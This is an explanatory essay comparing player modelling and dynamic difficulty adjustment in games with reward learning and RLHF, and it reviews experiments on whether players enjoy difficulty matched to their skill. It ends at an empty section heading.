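# What Player Modelling and Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Reveal About Inferring Preferences from Behaviour

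## What do adaptive games and reward learning both try to infer?

Adaptive games are video games that change during play, or between sessions, to suit the player. Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research in which developers estimate what people want an AI system to do from their behaviour, comparisons, ratings or reactions. Developers in both fields try to infer from a record of what someone did why they did it.

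A player who walks past a coin may not want it, may be unable to reach it, or may not have seen it. *Beyond Asking* (Lu, Yuan and Wang, 2026), a paper on building levels to suit individual players, starts from a similar problem, which is that someone who never collects an item may have no interest in it or may never have had the chance. The telemetry, the game's log of actions and results, can look identical in all these cases, but the right response differs. The designer can leave coins out of the next level for an uninterested player, but a player who cannot reach the coin needs a lower ledge, and one who overlooked it needs a brighter coin.

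### What a player model takes in and puts out

Game researchers put their guesses about a player's skill, habits, feelings or tastes into a player model, a computational description built from play data, reports or theory. *Player Modeling* (Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues, 2013) lists the possible inputs: the player's actions, bodily signals such as heart rate or facial expression, the current state of the game, and fixed facts about the person such as age or personality. The other signals are ambiguous without the state of the game. For example, skin conductance rises with both frustration and excitement, so the developer also has to include whether the player had just died or just finished the level. Actions are ambiguous too, because someone who barely touches the controls may be captivated and thinking hard, or bored and doing something else. The model's output is usually a category,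 a number on a scale, or a ranking of one experience above another.

Smith, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *An Inclusive Taxonomy of Player Modeling*, sort the outputs of player models in another way. Some models describe game actions, such as moves and upgrades. Others describe human reactions, such as heart rate, reported fun or a cancelled subscription. Many systems measure actions and then assume the reactions. One example is PaSSAGE, which picks story events to suit the player. It tracks what a player does and labels someone who fights a lot a "fighter". It then uses a table to look up how much a fighter would like each possible next event. The label comes from play data, but the table contains only the designers' beliefs about fighters. Smith and colleagues also describe a racing-track generator whose driving models imitate individual players but whose formula for fun is the same for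 everybody.

A model can therefore predict what players do accurately while misjudging what they like. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that predicting a move, inferring a preference and estimating an experience each need a different kind of evidence.

### Difficulty, flow and generated levels

Dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) automatically changes a game's difficulty in response to how the player is doing. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026) describes it as a control loop that measures some sign of performance, compares it with a target, and adjusts a setting to close the gap.

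The target difficulty often comes from flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for absorbed concentration. On this account, flow arises when challenge matches skill, while too much challenge makes people anxious and too little bores them. DDA therefore usually aims for a game that is "not too easy, not too hard", as *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) puts it. The same paper separates objective difficulty, the probability that a player fails a task, from subjective difficulty, the player's own view of how they did, which researchers can learn only by asking. Very few studies have looked at how the two relate. Yannakakis and colleagues also caution that most of the theories of emotion borrowed for this work were not developed from games and have not been tested on them. A system that tracks failures and adjusts difficulty to produce flow therefore measures players' ability but not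 their enjoyment, which its designers have to assume.

Experience-driven content generation does more than adjust difficulty. It produces levels or other game content by search or learning, guided by a model of how players will experience the result. Yannakakis and Togelius (2011) introduced the framework in *Experience-Driven Procedural Content Generation*, and Yannakakis and Togelius (2015), a shorter paper with the same title, breaks it into four parts. These are a model of experience, which depends on both the content and the player; a measure of quality that uses this model to score content; a way of representing content that makes it easy to search; and a generator that looks for content that scores well. The score can be calculated directly from features of the level, such as the number of paths out of a maze, or by having an artificial player play through it. The designer first has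 to decide what the score should measure, a problem Yannakakis and Togelius call ill-posed.

### Reward functions

That score is much like what AI researchers call a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number standing for how much people want it. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn more reward. Someone has to supply the reward function, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where it is unclear what formula over the robot's sensor readings would capture a well-scrambled egg.

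Reward learning instead estimates the reward function from people's behaviour or judgements. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the researcher observes behaviour and asks which reward would make it sensible. In preference comparison, a person picks the better of two outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to such judgements, then train an AI system to score well on that model.

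Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. A program played Atari games or controlled simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the program's behaviour and said which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict their answers, and its predictions served as the program's reward. People typically took three to five seconds to answer, and the program learned most of the tasks with between half an hour and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

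*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a similar process for language models. Developers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions. They then train a reward model, itself a language model, on human comparisons of responses, and use reinforcement learning to raise the first model's score. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), comparisons are the most common kind of subjective feedback for such models, largely because annotators can supply them in bulk.

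### The choice rule

To get from choices to rewards, researchers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the logistic choice rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

A person is more likely to choose better options but is not certain to choose the best one. The parameter β measures how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always picking the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify this exponential rule in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If a researcher knows only that someone's choices fall, on average, within some margin of the best, the rule is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that (the one with maximum entropy). A wider margin means a lower β.

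In the coin example, picking up the coin might be worth 1 to the player and walking on worth 0. With β = 1, the two options have weights exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0) = 1, so the player takes the coin with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. With β = 3, the probability is 95%.

An analyst can also use the rule in reverse, to infer what a player values from what the player does. The analyst does not know whether this player likes coins (value 1) or finds them a nuisance (value −1), and starts at even odds. With β = 1, a player who likes coins still walks past one 27% of the time, and a player who dislikes them does so 73% of the time. Walking past one coin therefore makes dislike 2.7 times as likely as liking, and walking past three makes it 20 times as likely.

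But if the coins all sat on ledges that the player could not reach, both kinds of player would walk past every time, and three hundred missed coins would not change the odds. A person's choice set is the options open to them at the moment of choosing, including those they decline. An analyst who wrongly included the coin in the choice set would calculate odds of 20 to 1 from missed coins that are not evidence either way.

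For comparisons the same rule takes the form known as Bradley–Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two outputs. This is the logistic rule with two options and β set to 1, which fixes the unit of reward. An output whose reward is one point higher again has a 73% chance of being picked. Developers adjust the reward model until these predicted probabilities fit the recorded answers as closely as possible. To account for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so even a much worse clip should win about one comparison in twenty.

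Jeon and colleagues show that demonstrations and comparisons differ mainly in the choice set. In a comparison, the researcher shows the person both options. In a demonstration, the choice set is everything the person could have done, which the researcher has to guess. Researchers studying players nearly always face this harder case, although the game's code can help by listing which moves were legal.

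Reward learning also uses a formula similar to one used in games. Christiano and colleagues liken their reward scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The number represents playing strength in chess and how much people prefer a piece of behaviour in RLHF, so a good fit to the data doesn't prove that the number measures liking.

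### Doing, being able, enjoying, endorsing

"Value" is a loose term in these formulas, so we need to distinguish what a person does, what they can do, what they enjoy at the time, and what they endorse on reflection.

Predictions of what people do are the easiest to check, because the next action either matches or it doesn't. Luo and colleagues report on a chess model that adapts to one player from about twenty games and then predicts 53.2% of that player's moves in new positions, compared with 51.4% for a model given only the player's skill level. This improvement does not require a theory of what the player likes about chess.

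What people can do depends on what they notice as well as on their skill. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper packet that holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a taste for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Lack of skill misleads in the same way. In an example from *I Know What You Meant* (2020), a person guiding a robot that carries a cup struggles to keep the cup upright. If the robot's software overestimates the person's ability, it will infer that they wanted a spill.

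Enjoyment at the time is harder to observe. Researchers often measure engagement instead, using data such as rounds played or return visits, but Luo and colleagues note that return visits do not directly measure enjoyment.

People also do things they would rather not do, sometimes with pleasure. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider somebody who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still miss what they value. The logistic rule cannot correct for this, because it treats every departure from the best choice as random noise, while temptation biases choices in the same direction each time. Evans and colleagues built temptation into the choice model and gave it three simulated trips on which somebody ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian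 café once. Their model put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 0.59 depends on how much random error the researchers allowed for. Treating the preference formed at a distance as the real one is also their judgement, which choice data alone cannot settle.

RLHF does not fit neatly under any of these headings. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, raters read a one- or two-sentence description of the task before judging any clips, so their answers expressed what they thought the task required, not necessarily what they enjoyed watching.

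### The loop

Adaptive games and reward learning both observe people, infer something about them, change what they encounter, and observe them again. Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca (2025), in *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation*, looked for game studies from 2015 to 2025 that combined player data, a model of the player's experience and adapted content in one working system and tested it on people. They found 23. Such systems were fairly rare in the literature they searched, but their search terms required words such as "stress" or "horror", so the count is weak evidence about games at large.

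Adaptive games and reward learning differ mainly in what they change. An adaptive game changes the player's environment. *Minibal* (2026) notes that DDA typically alters the game's parameters and not how a computer opponent makes decisions. Reward learning usually changes how the AI system itself behaves. In the Atari experiments, the program played while people only watched and judged. The distinction is less clear for chatbots, because the system's replies are the user's environment.

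Repeating the loop can correct mistakes. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training kept their program from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But repetition can also reinforce mistakes because, as Luo and colleagues point out, personalised content shapes the behaviour that developers observe next. Suppose a designer takes the missed coin as a sign of dislike and puts fewer coins in the next level. The player then picks up fewer coins, and the new telemetry seems to support the wrong model.

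## How does a game adjust its difficulty to a player?

A system for dynamic difficulty adjustment needs a number to measure difficulty, such as win rate, health lost or completion time, which *Fast Game Content Adaptation Through Bayesian-based Player Modelling* (2021) calls a challenge function. The target for this number matters as much as the measurement, because the target determines how the game responds to its estimate of how the player is doing.

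### Hamlet

*AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, by Hunicke and Chapman, described an early and unusually explicit system called Hamlet in 2004. Hamlet is a set of software libraries inside the engine of Valve's first-person shooter Half-Life. It is designed to detect "flailing", when a player repeatedly comes close to lacking the resources to deal with what is in front of them. In a shooter this usually means running short of health or ammunition. Hunicke and Chapman therefore treated health as stock and enemy fire as demand, borrowing from inventory theory, the mathematics a shop can use to decide how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain.

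Hamlet first records the damage that the player takes, which gives an average per second, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. It then projects forward. The damage over the next t seconds is a sum of many random amounts, and such sums tend towards a bell curve, here with mean tμ and standard deviation σ√t. If the player's current health is z, the chance of running out is:

P(shortfall) = P(damage > z) = 1 − Φ((z − tμ) / (σ√t))

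Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose a player loses an average of 5 points of health per second, with a standard deviation of 5, and the next fight will last nine seconds. The expected damage is 45, with a standard deviation of 15. A player with 60 health is one standard deviation above the expected damage, so the chance of running out of health is about 16%. With 45 health, the chance is 50%. A 15-point health pack would lower it to 16%, as would weakening the enemies until the expected damage fell to 30, if the standard deviation stayed at 15.

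The formula assumes that the chance of being hit stays constant and that one hit does not make another more likely. Firefights often break the second assumption, because a player caught in the open tends to take several hits in a row. Clustered hits widen the spread of damage. If the true standard deviation were 30, the player with 60 health would have a 31% chance of a shortfall, nearly twice what Hamlet would calculate. Hunicke and Chapman acknowledge the assumptions and call the result a "crude indicator" of when a player needs help.

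Hunicke and Chapman give Hamlet's thresholds as levels of health rather than as a probability at which it should intervene, and the levels depend on which of two policies is running. The Comfort Zone policy aims to keep the player at about 50% health, with occasional dips towards 25% and rises towards 75%. The Discomfort Zone policy, for more experienced players, aims to have them fighting back from 15% or 20% health most of the time. A player who hovers at 20% therefore needs help under the Comfort Zone policy but is on target under the Discomfort Zone policy, although the damage data are identical. Hamlet's calculation can't determine which policy the player would like better. Hunicke and Chapman use experience as a guide, but plenty of experienced players might want a relaxing game.

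Hunicke and Chapman planned two kinds of intervention. Reactive interventions change enemies that are already attacking, for example by making their shots less accurate. Their effect is predictable, but the player may notice an enemy behaving oddly. Proactive interventions change enemies and supplies that have not yet appeared. Players are less likely to notice them, but it is harder to know whether they will help. In the worst case, they require further reactive corrections and the game becomes erratic.

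In the paper's example, a player with 45% health meets four enemies and keeps dying with most of them still standing. Hamlet might add a health pack, strengthen the player's ammunition or weaken the enemies' attacks. If the player still needs help, it might put more supplies on the bodies of defeated enemies, or replace the enemies ahead with a type that this player has handled better. Hamlet also assigns each intervention a cost, based partly on how often the player has died at that spot and how many times it has already intervened. The cost is meant to keep the help from becoming repetitive or obvious.

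### Hunicke's player test

Hunicke and Chapman proposed to test Hamlet by attaching heart-rate monitors to players. They would count it a success if adjustment kept players alive longer while keeping them equally aroused. This would have checked, as far as heart rate can show, whether the help made the game dull, but not whether players wanted the help.

Hunicke published a test with players in 2005. According to *Skilled Experience Catalogue* (Glavin and Madden, 2018), the test examined whether a game could adjust its difficulty effectively without degrading the core experience, and preliminary results showed that players performed better and kept their sense of agency and accomplishment. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) summarises the same work more generously, as showing that adjustment can improve the player's experience without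 sophisticated AI.

Glavin and Madden's wording supports a weaker conclusion. A system that supplies health packs and weakens enemies should make players perform better, so that result mainly confirms that Hamlet worked as designed. The finding about agency is more interesting, because players could easily have felt that their own actions mattered little. But players can keep a sense of accomplishment without enjoying the game more. Robb and Zhang (2022), in *Performance-Based Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment and Player Experience in a 2D Digital Game*, later found better performance without a significant difference in enjoyment.

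### Rubber-banding and the Left 4 Dead director

Racing games can adjust difficulty without any forecast. In rubber-banding, the computer's cars speed up when they fall behind the player and slow down when they get ahead, as if elastic joined the vehicles. Suppose a computer's car normally drives at 200 km/h and gains 1 km/h for every five metres it is behind. A player who holds 205 km/h will pull away until the gap reaches 25 metres, when the computer's car is also doing 205. For a player who holds 210, the gap stops growing at 50 metres. Better driving still earns a lead, but a much smaller one than it would against rivals at a fixed speed.

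This rule responds the same way to a slow driver, a good driver who has just crashed, and someone who has stopped to look at the view. It can also look absurd. *Dynamic game difficulty balancing*, an encyclopedia article, says designers should avoid the rubber-band effect by adjusting opponents in moderation.

Left 4 Dead, Valve's cooperative zombie shooter, adjusts its pace using software called the director, which keeps a running estimate of each player's stress. The estimate rises when a player takes damage or when zombies die close by, and it falls during quiet spells. The director sends zombies until stress peaks, keeps up the pressure briefly, and then holds most of them back so that the players can recover. It is meant to produce peaks and rests, unlike Hamlet's Comfort Zone, which is meant to keep a quantity within a range. According to Sepulveda and colleagues, breaks between challenges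 keep players from feeling overwhelmed.

The stress estimate comes from events in the game, so a calm expert and a panicking beginner who take the same damage in the same fight will get similar scores. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* classes the director among systems that adapt quickly using shallow performance measures, without diagnosing why a person is struggling. The paper traces this approach to teaching programs from 1969 onwards, which followed rules such as slowing a presentation by 20% if the learner's accuracy fell below 70%.

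### Opponents that learn

A game can also change its difficulty by changing how the computer's characters fight. In *Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting*, Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues (2006) developed a method for role-playing games, in which a character may have hundreds of possible actions each turn. Game publishers were wary of opponents that learn during play, because those opponents might learn to play badly after the game had been sold. Dynamic scripting reduces this risk by having the computer choose among tactics that people have already written.

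Each type of character has a rulebase, a list of rules for how to fight, and each rule has a weight. Before a fight, the program draws a set number of rules at random to form the character's script, with heavier rules more likely to come up. After the fight, it raises the weights of the rules the character used if its side did well and lowers them if it did badly. It then adjusts the other weights in the opposite direction to keep the total the same. Suppose ten rules each have a weight of 100, and so a 10% chance on the first draw. If one rule contributes to a win and gains 45 points, the other nine lose 5 each. The successful rule then has a 14.5% chance on the first draw, and the others have 9.5% each.

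Left to itself, this process produces opponents that are as hard to beat as the rules allow. Spronck and colleagues therefore tried three ways of scaling the difficulty, which Glavin and Madden summarise:

- High-fitness penalising changes how much the program rewards strong performance. The most rewarded level of performance goes down after the computer wins and up after it loses, so the program stops favouring its most effective tactics against a weak player.
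- Weight clipping changes the maximum weight that a rule can have. With a low maximum, good rules can't become much more likely than mediocre ones.
- Top culling lets weights rise above the maximum but leaves any rule above it out of the script. The computer has to fight without its best tactics until the player starts winning.

Top culling worked best. Its results varied little, and it was the only one of the three methods that produced an even game against inferior tactics. This is probably because culling removes the strongest rules, while clipping only makes them less common, so they still turn up by chance. These experiments set the adaptive characters against manually designed tactics in a simulation closely related to the game Baldur's Gate, so they showed that the method could even out fights, but not whether people would enjoy them. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment via Dynamic Scripting*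 describes a later trial of the technique with 42 people in a brawler game. The researchers then recommended testing longer sessions and more than one method of adjustment.

Spronck and colleagues also mention that a few commercial games had let players give immediate feedback on a computer character's decisions by marking them as desired or undesired. This feedback gives some information about what the player wants, which wins and losses do not. The researchers did not use this approach because they wanted the game to adapt automatically.

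Glavin and Madden's own system doesn't need hand-written tactics. They used reinforcement learning to train a computer opponent for the shooter Unreal Tournament 2004, giving it 250 points when it damaged its enemy and taking away 1 point when it missed. It died almost 9,000 times over a hundred half-hour games. They saved a copy of what it had learned after every hundred deaths, which gave them 90 versions ranging from complete novice to fairly competent.

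In a later match, the opponent switches between these versions according to the score. If the opponent is more than five kills ahead, it goes back one version each time the player dies. If it is more than five behind, it moves forward one version after each death. The researchers chose five after preliminary runs, and note that a larger margin would make the changes less noticeable while a smaller one would make them faster. In their tests, one set of saved versions could closely match scripted opponents at five skill levels.

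### Balancing a board game without a player model

Dynamic scripting and the saved versions both need several fights or kills before they can adapt. *Minibal*, a 2026 paper on board games, presents a method that adapts within a single game and keeps no record of the opponent. The method starts from minimax, the classic way to search a game tree, the branching set of possible moves and replies. A minimax program scores the positions it can reach, works backwards assuming both sides play their best moves, and chooses the move with the highest score for itself.

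The successful version of Minibal uses the same kind of search but chooses the move with the smallest positive score. If every move has a negative score, it takes the one closest to zero. If three moves score +0.6, +0.1 and −0.05, minimax would play the first and Minibal the second. When a weaker opponent makes a mistake, the program gains an advantage, and Minibal then picks a move that gives most of it back. It doesn't need a separate estimate of the opponent's skill, because the position already reflects the opponent's mistakes.

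The researchers tested the method on seven games, including chess, international draughts and xiangqi (Chinese chess). They gave the balancing program strong evaluation functions (learned formulas that score positions) and had it play programs with much weaker ones. With 20 seconds per move, ordinary minimax won 95% of its games and lost 2%. Minibal won 21%, drew 54% and lost 24%. An earlier version chose the move with the score closest to zero, whether positive or negative, so it would have played the −0.05 move in the example. It won about 1% of its games and lost roughly 69%, perhaps because it kept entering slightly losing positions that even weak opponents could convert into wins.

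Minibal still won too often against an extremely weak opponent. Its average result was +0.38, compared with +1.00 for minimax, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game). It also sometimes passed up an obvious win for a move it scored as only slightly favourable, and then lost, which a human opponent might find patronising. When the researchers made it take any win it had already proved, its average result against the ordinary weak programs rose from −0.03 to +0.10.

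No people played in these experiments, but the paper describes the resulting games as inherently more engaging for human players because they are closer and the weaker side wins more often. A person might well prefer this to losing 95% of the time, but it is much less clear whether they would enjoy drawing more than half their games.

### Where the preference comes from

All of these systems combine something that the software works out during play with something that a designer decided in advance:

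| System | What the software works out | What the designer fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlet | The chance that the player will run out of health | The range of health to aim for |
| Rubber-banding | The gap between the cars | How close the race should be |
| Left 4 Dead director | How stressed each player is | The rhythm of peaks and rests |
| Dynamic scripting with top culling | Which rules win fights against this player | The rules themselves, and the aim of an even fight |
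| Glavin and Madden's saved versions | Who is ahead, and by how many kills | The five-kill margin |
| Minibal | How good each position is for the program | The aim of winning as narrowly as possible |

The middle column contains no preferences, so the designer has to assume one. The assumption is often reasonable, since few people want to die at the same spot twenty times. But a player who wants to lose badly to a stronger opponent and learn from it will get the same even match as everyone else. More data on wins and losses won't correct this, because the software uses the data only to work out how to reach the target.

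Designers can at least choose the target carefully. Sepulveda and colleagues suggest dividing a player's current performance by the performance expected at that point in the game. With a margin of 0.2, a result below 0.8 means the game is too hard, and a result above 1.2 means it is too easy. They think guessing the expected performance is the worst way to set it, even for an experienced developer. It is better to have people test the game, survey them afterwards, and use the data from those who had fun.

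This brings evidence about enjoyment into the system, but the evidence comes from other people. Suppose the testers who had fun had typically beaten ten enemies after five minutes. A new player who has beaten seven scores 0.7, and the game gets easier. That helps if the player is struggling, but someone who spent the time exploring would also score 0.7 and get unwanted help. Some systems have a different goal, such as keeping people playing for longer, so they have to predict when a player will retry a level or quit.

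Players also have little chance to object, because designers usually try to hide the adjustments. Sepulveda and colleagues advise making changes while the player is dead, between scenes or out of sight. Glavin and Madden describe experiments on aiming assistance in which snapping the player's crosshairs onto the target's head worked well but was too noticeable to be useful for balancing. Hiding the help makes sense because obvious help can spoil a victory. But a player who doesn't know about the help can't turn it down, so the designer loses a simple way to find out whether it was welcome.

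### How typical are these designs?

In a review revised in June 2026, Lopes and colleagues examined 23 adaptive game systems. Twenty adjusted difficulty, often alongside another goal such as engagement or rehabilitation. Telemetry was the most common input. Most systems relied on hand-written rules or similar methods based on expert knowledge, which are easy to interpret and need little data. The reviewers counted 21 uses of such methods for choosing what to change in the game, compared with five of machine-learning models.

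Emotion was a stated goal in seven of the 23, and five of those seven also aimed to adjust difficulty. Several systems measured brain activity, skin conductance or facial expressions and used the results to make the game easier or harder. The clearest exception was a horror game, tested on 24 people, that used bodily signals to estimate players' arousal and how pleasant or unpleasant their feelings were. It then changed the level layout, sound, visual effects and enemies to shape those feelings.

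The search behind these numbers was narrow. Papers had to mention procedural content generation (the automatic production of game content) as well as a word such as "horror", "stress" or "anxiety". The search returned 672 records, including duplicates, and would have missed a study of an adaptive shooter that never mentioned content generation. The review's finding about emotion is harder to dismiss, because these emotion words should have turned up more games that try to influence feelings than a general search would, but the reviewers warn that they may have missed biofeedback research that uses different terms.

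Only one of the 20 difficulty-adjusting systems worked without telemetry. It was a virtual-reality exercise game, tested on 19 people, that used players' feedback after each level to set the difficulty.

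## Do players prefer difficulty that matches their skill?

Most systems that adjust difficulty try to match challenge to skill because their designers expect players to enjoy this most. If the designers are right, a graph of enjoyment against difficulty should look like an upside-down U, with its peak where challenge equals skill.

Researchers disagree about what chance of success people find most motivating or enjoyable. Lomas, Patel and colleagues (2013) cite several estimates in *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments*. Atkinson predicted that people would be most motivated with a 50% chance of success, while Shapira put the best chance at 25–40%. In a study of online chess by Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi, players most enjoyed facing opponents rated about 262 points above them, whom they could expect to beat about one time in five. Because these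 estimates range from about 20% to 50%, advice to "match the player's skill" leaves unclear how hard a game should be.

The way researchers usually measure the match is also a problem. *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023) discusses a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of results) of 28 studies that all relied on people's own ratings of difficulty, skill or balance. Few people would call a game "too hard" and say they enjoyed it more than a balanced one, so such ratings make the theory true almost by definition. Even so, the meta-analysis found only a small relation, with balance accounting for about 6% of the variation in motivation. In better tests, researchers set the difficulty, assign players to it at random and measure enjoyment separately.

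### Players often like easy games

Klimmt, Blake and colleagues (2009), in *Player Performance, Satisfaction, and Video Game Enjoyment*, had 74 male students play the shooter Unreal Tournament 2 for ten minutes on an easy, medium or very hard setting. Those on the easy setting enjoyed the game most, rating it 4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for medium and 3.53 for very hard. This was true even though all the students had rated their experience with shooters at 5 or more out of 10, and so should have found the easy setting dull. Students on that setting killed 24 enemies on average and died fewer than twice. They knew it was easy but were still proud of how they had done.

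On the medium setting, players killed about nine enemies and died about 15 times, so they won roughly 37% of their fights, compared with 93% on the easy setting. If enjoyment peaked at a 50% win rate, players should have enjoyed the medium setting more than the easy one. But a peak at 75% would fit the results, because 93% is much closer to 75% than 37% is. The experiment is therefore evidence that an even match isn't ideal, but weaker evidence that enjoyment doesn't peak at all.

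Lomas and colleagues tested many more settings. Their game, Battleship Numberline, teaches children to estimate numbers. A player might learn that a submarine is at 20 on a line from 0 to 100 and click where they think 20 is. A larger submarine allows a larger error, which makes the game easier without changing the task. In the first experiment, of 10,478 sessions, players hit the smallest targets 29% of the time and the largest 63% of the time. They made an average of 17.0 attempts with the largest targets and 12.6 with the smallest, and spent 18% longer on the largest.

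Players still missed often in the easiest version, so it might not have been easy enough to reach the peak. Lomas and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 69,642 sessions, targets covering up to 40% of the line and time limits from two to 30 seconds. They also varied which numbers players had to find and the order in which they appeared. People again played longer when the game was easier, and the researchers found no point at which making it easier put players off. They had little data on success rates above 90%, so a peak could still lie there, but it would be far above the 20–50% earlier researchers had proposed.

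When the program repeated a question immediately after a miss, players got more answers right but hardly played any longer. Players given 45 different fractions played longer than those given six, although both groups succeeded about equally often. Variety may therefore explain some of the appeal that designers attribute to challenge, since harder levels often include new things to do.

*The pleasures of success* offers one explanation for the appeal of easy games. Among 213 people who played a jumping game, those who performed better enjoyed it more, partly because they felt more capable. The study did not set the difficulty at random, so some people may have played better because they were enjoying themselves.

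Khajah, Mozer and colleagues (2016) used Bayesian optimisation to search for engaging settings instead of comparing a few chosen in advance. In this method, a program builds a statistical model of the results so far, then tests settings that look promising or where the model's predictions are still uncertain. This takes fewer trials than testing every combination. In versions of the games Flappy Bird and Spring Ninja, the researchers varied features such as the gap between obstacles and measured how long people chose to keep playing. Changing the visible obstacles affected playing time only when combined with small, hidden corrections to the player's course. This suggests that people wanted to feel competent, which is not quite the same as wanting an even challenge.

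### Experiments that found no difference

Cutting and colleagues tested whether people find close games more engaging, using a computer opponent similar to the board-game program Minibal, whose designers did not run such a test. They built a short strategy game in which two sides collect coins from a shrinking board. The computer simulates how the game might end after each possible move, and favours moves that lead towards a chosen final margin. The researchers set this margin to a 15-point win for the player, a draw or a 15-point loss. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

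The 311 participants played two full games each, filled in a questionnaire about enjoyment, and then chose whether to play again without further pay.

| | Easy | Balanced | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who won | 100% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| Players who drew | 0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Players who lost | 0% | 63.3% | 94.1% |
| Average enjoyment score | 39.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Chose to play again | 20% | 29% | 30% |

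Neither enjoyment nor the choice to play again differed significantly between the groups. Enjoyment scores differed by less than two points between groups, while they typically varied by seven to nine points within each group. The replay result is less certain, because a study with groups of about 100 people could easily miss a real difference between 20% and 30%, which would matter to a game company. But players chose to replay the hard game as often as the balanced one, so the replay rates do not suggest a preference for balance either. Cutting and colleagues also report a small correlation between winning and playing again, which they take as a sign that easier games are more engaging. That interpretation seems hard to reconcile with the 20% replay rate in the group where everybody won.

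The typical player in a "balanced" game in this experiment lost by one point, and people may feel quite differently about losing by one and winning by one. The third experiment in *Is Difficulty Overrated?* (2017), a follow-up by Lomas and colleagues, covered 6,511 sessions and found that suspense in close games increased motivation. But a game can be close without being hard, so this is not direct evidence that players prefer difficulty matched to their skill.

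Robb and Zhang tested a system that adjusts difficulty during play. Their participants dodged meteors and caught stars for 15 minutes. In one version the meteors always fell at the same speed, in another they got faster at every level, and in the third they sped up or slowed down every five seconds depending on how the player was doing. Robb and Zhang recruited 300 people online and kept 221 after removing those who seemed not to have played or not to have read the questions.

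The adaptive group had a median score of 5.05 out of 8, compared with 4.61 at constant speed and 3.74 at steadily rising speed. But median enjoyment was 6 out of 7 in both the adaptive and constant groups and 5 in the rising group, and median flow was highest at constant speed. Neither enjoyment nor flow differed significantly between groups. Robb and Zhang removed some people from the adaptive group because their meteors had quickly slowed to the minimum speed and stayed there. They meant to exclude people who had left the game running, but they may also have removed some very weak players from that group alone, which would inflate its scores.

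The adaptive version favoured the player rather than aiming for an even challenge. It sped up only if the player had avoided every meteor in the last five seconds and had a perfect score for the level so far, so one early mistake kept the meteors slowing down until the level ended. Robb and Zhang had found no research to guide their choice of target success rate, so they tried rates between 75% and 100% themselves and picked the one they found most satisfying. This system did not detectably improve enjoyment, but one with a different target might have.

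### Evidence for a peak in the middle

*Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) is the largest recent study to support a preference for intermediate difficulty. It analysed about 262,000 player-made levels and 1.8 million votes from Robozzle (a programming puzzle), Trackmania (a racing game) and Super Mario Maker. In all three games, levels of intermediate difficulty were the most popular.

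The measures for Robozzle and Trackmania have weaknesses. Robozzle players rated the difficulty themselves, so the problem of circular ratings returns, as Brändle and colleagues acknowledge. For Trackmania, the researchers counted the awards each track had received, but a track may collect more awards because more people drive on it. The Super Mario Maker data are better, because difficulty is the share of players who failed to finish a level and enjoyment is the share who gave it a star. The result was less clear-cut, however, because among the easier levels players preferred the very easy ones to slightly harder ones.

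None of this measures difficulty against an individual's skill, since a level that half of all players finish may be trivial for one person and hopeless for another. The votes show that moderately difficult levels are popular with the people who choose to play them, but not that each person prefers a level matched to their own ability. Players could also be voting for good design, if well-designed levels tend to be moderately difficult.

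Brändle and colleagues think the peak comes from learning, because people enjoy an activity when it improves their understanding of how something works. People have little left to learn from an easy task and nothing to build on in a very hard one, so they usually progress fastest in between. The researchers tested this with a game in which people guessed numbers produced by a series of machines, some much more predictable than others. Participants could move to a new machine after three guesses and earned nothing extra for good guesses. How long they stayed with a machine depended on how much progress they could make and whether it was as hard as they had expected.

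Some trials of adaptive systems have also had positive results. Robb and Zhang describe an experiment by Altimira and colleagues, who projected a table-tennis table onto a surface and shrank one player's half to even out the score. Players reported being more engaged with the adjustment than without it. In a four-month field trial by Xue and colleagues, adjustment increased the time people spent on a mobile game, which is evidence about retention but not directly about enjoyment.

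### What defenders of matching can say

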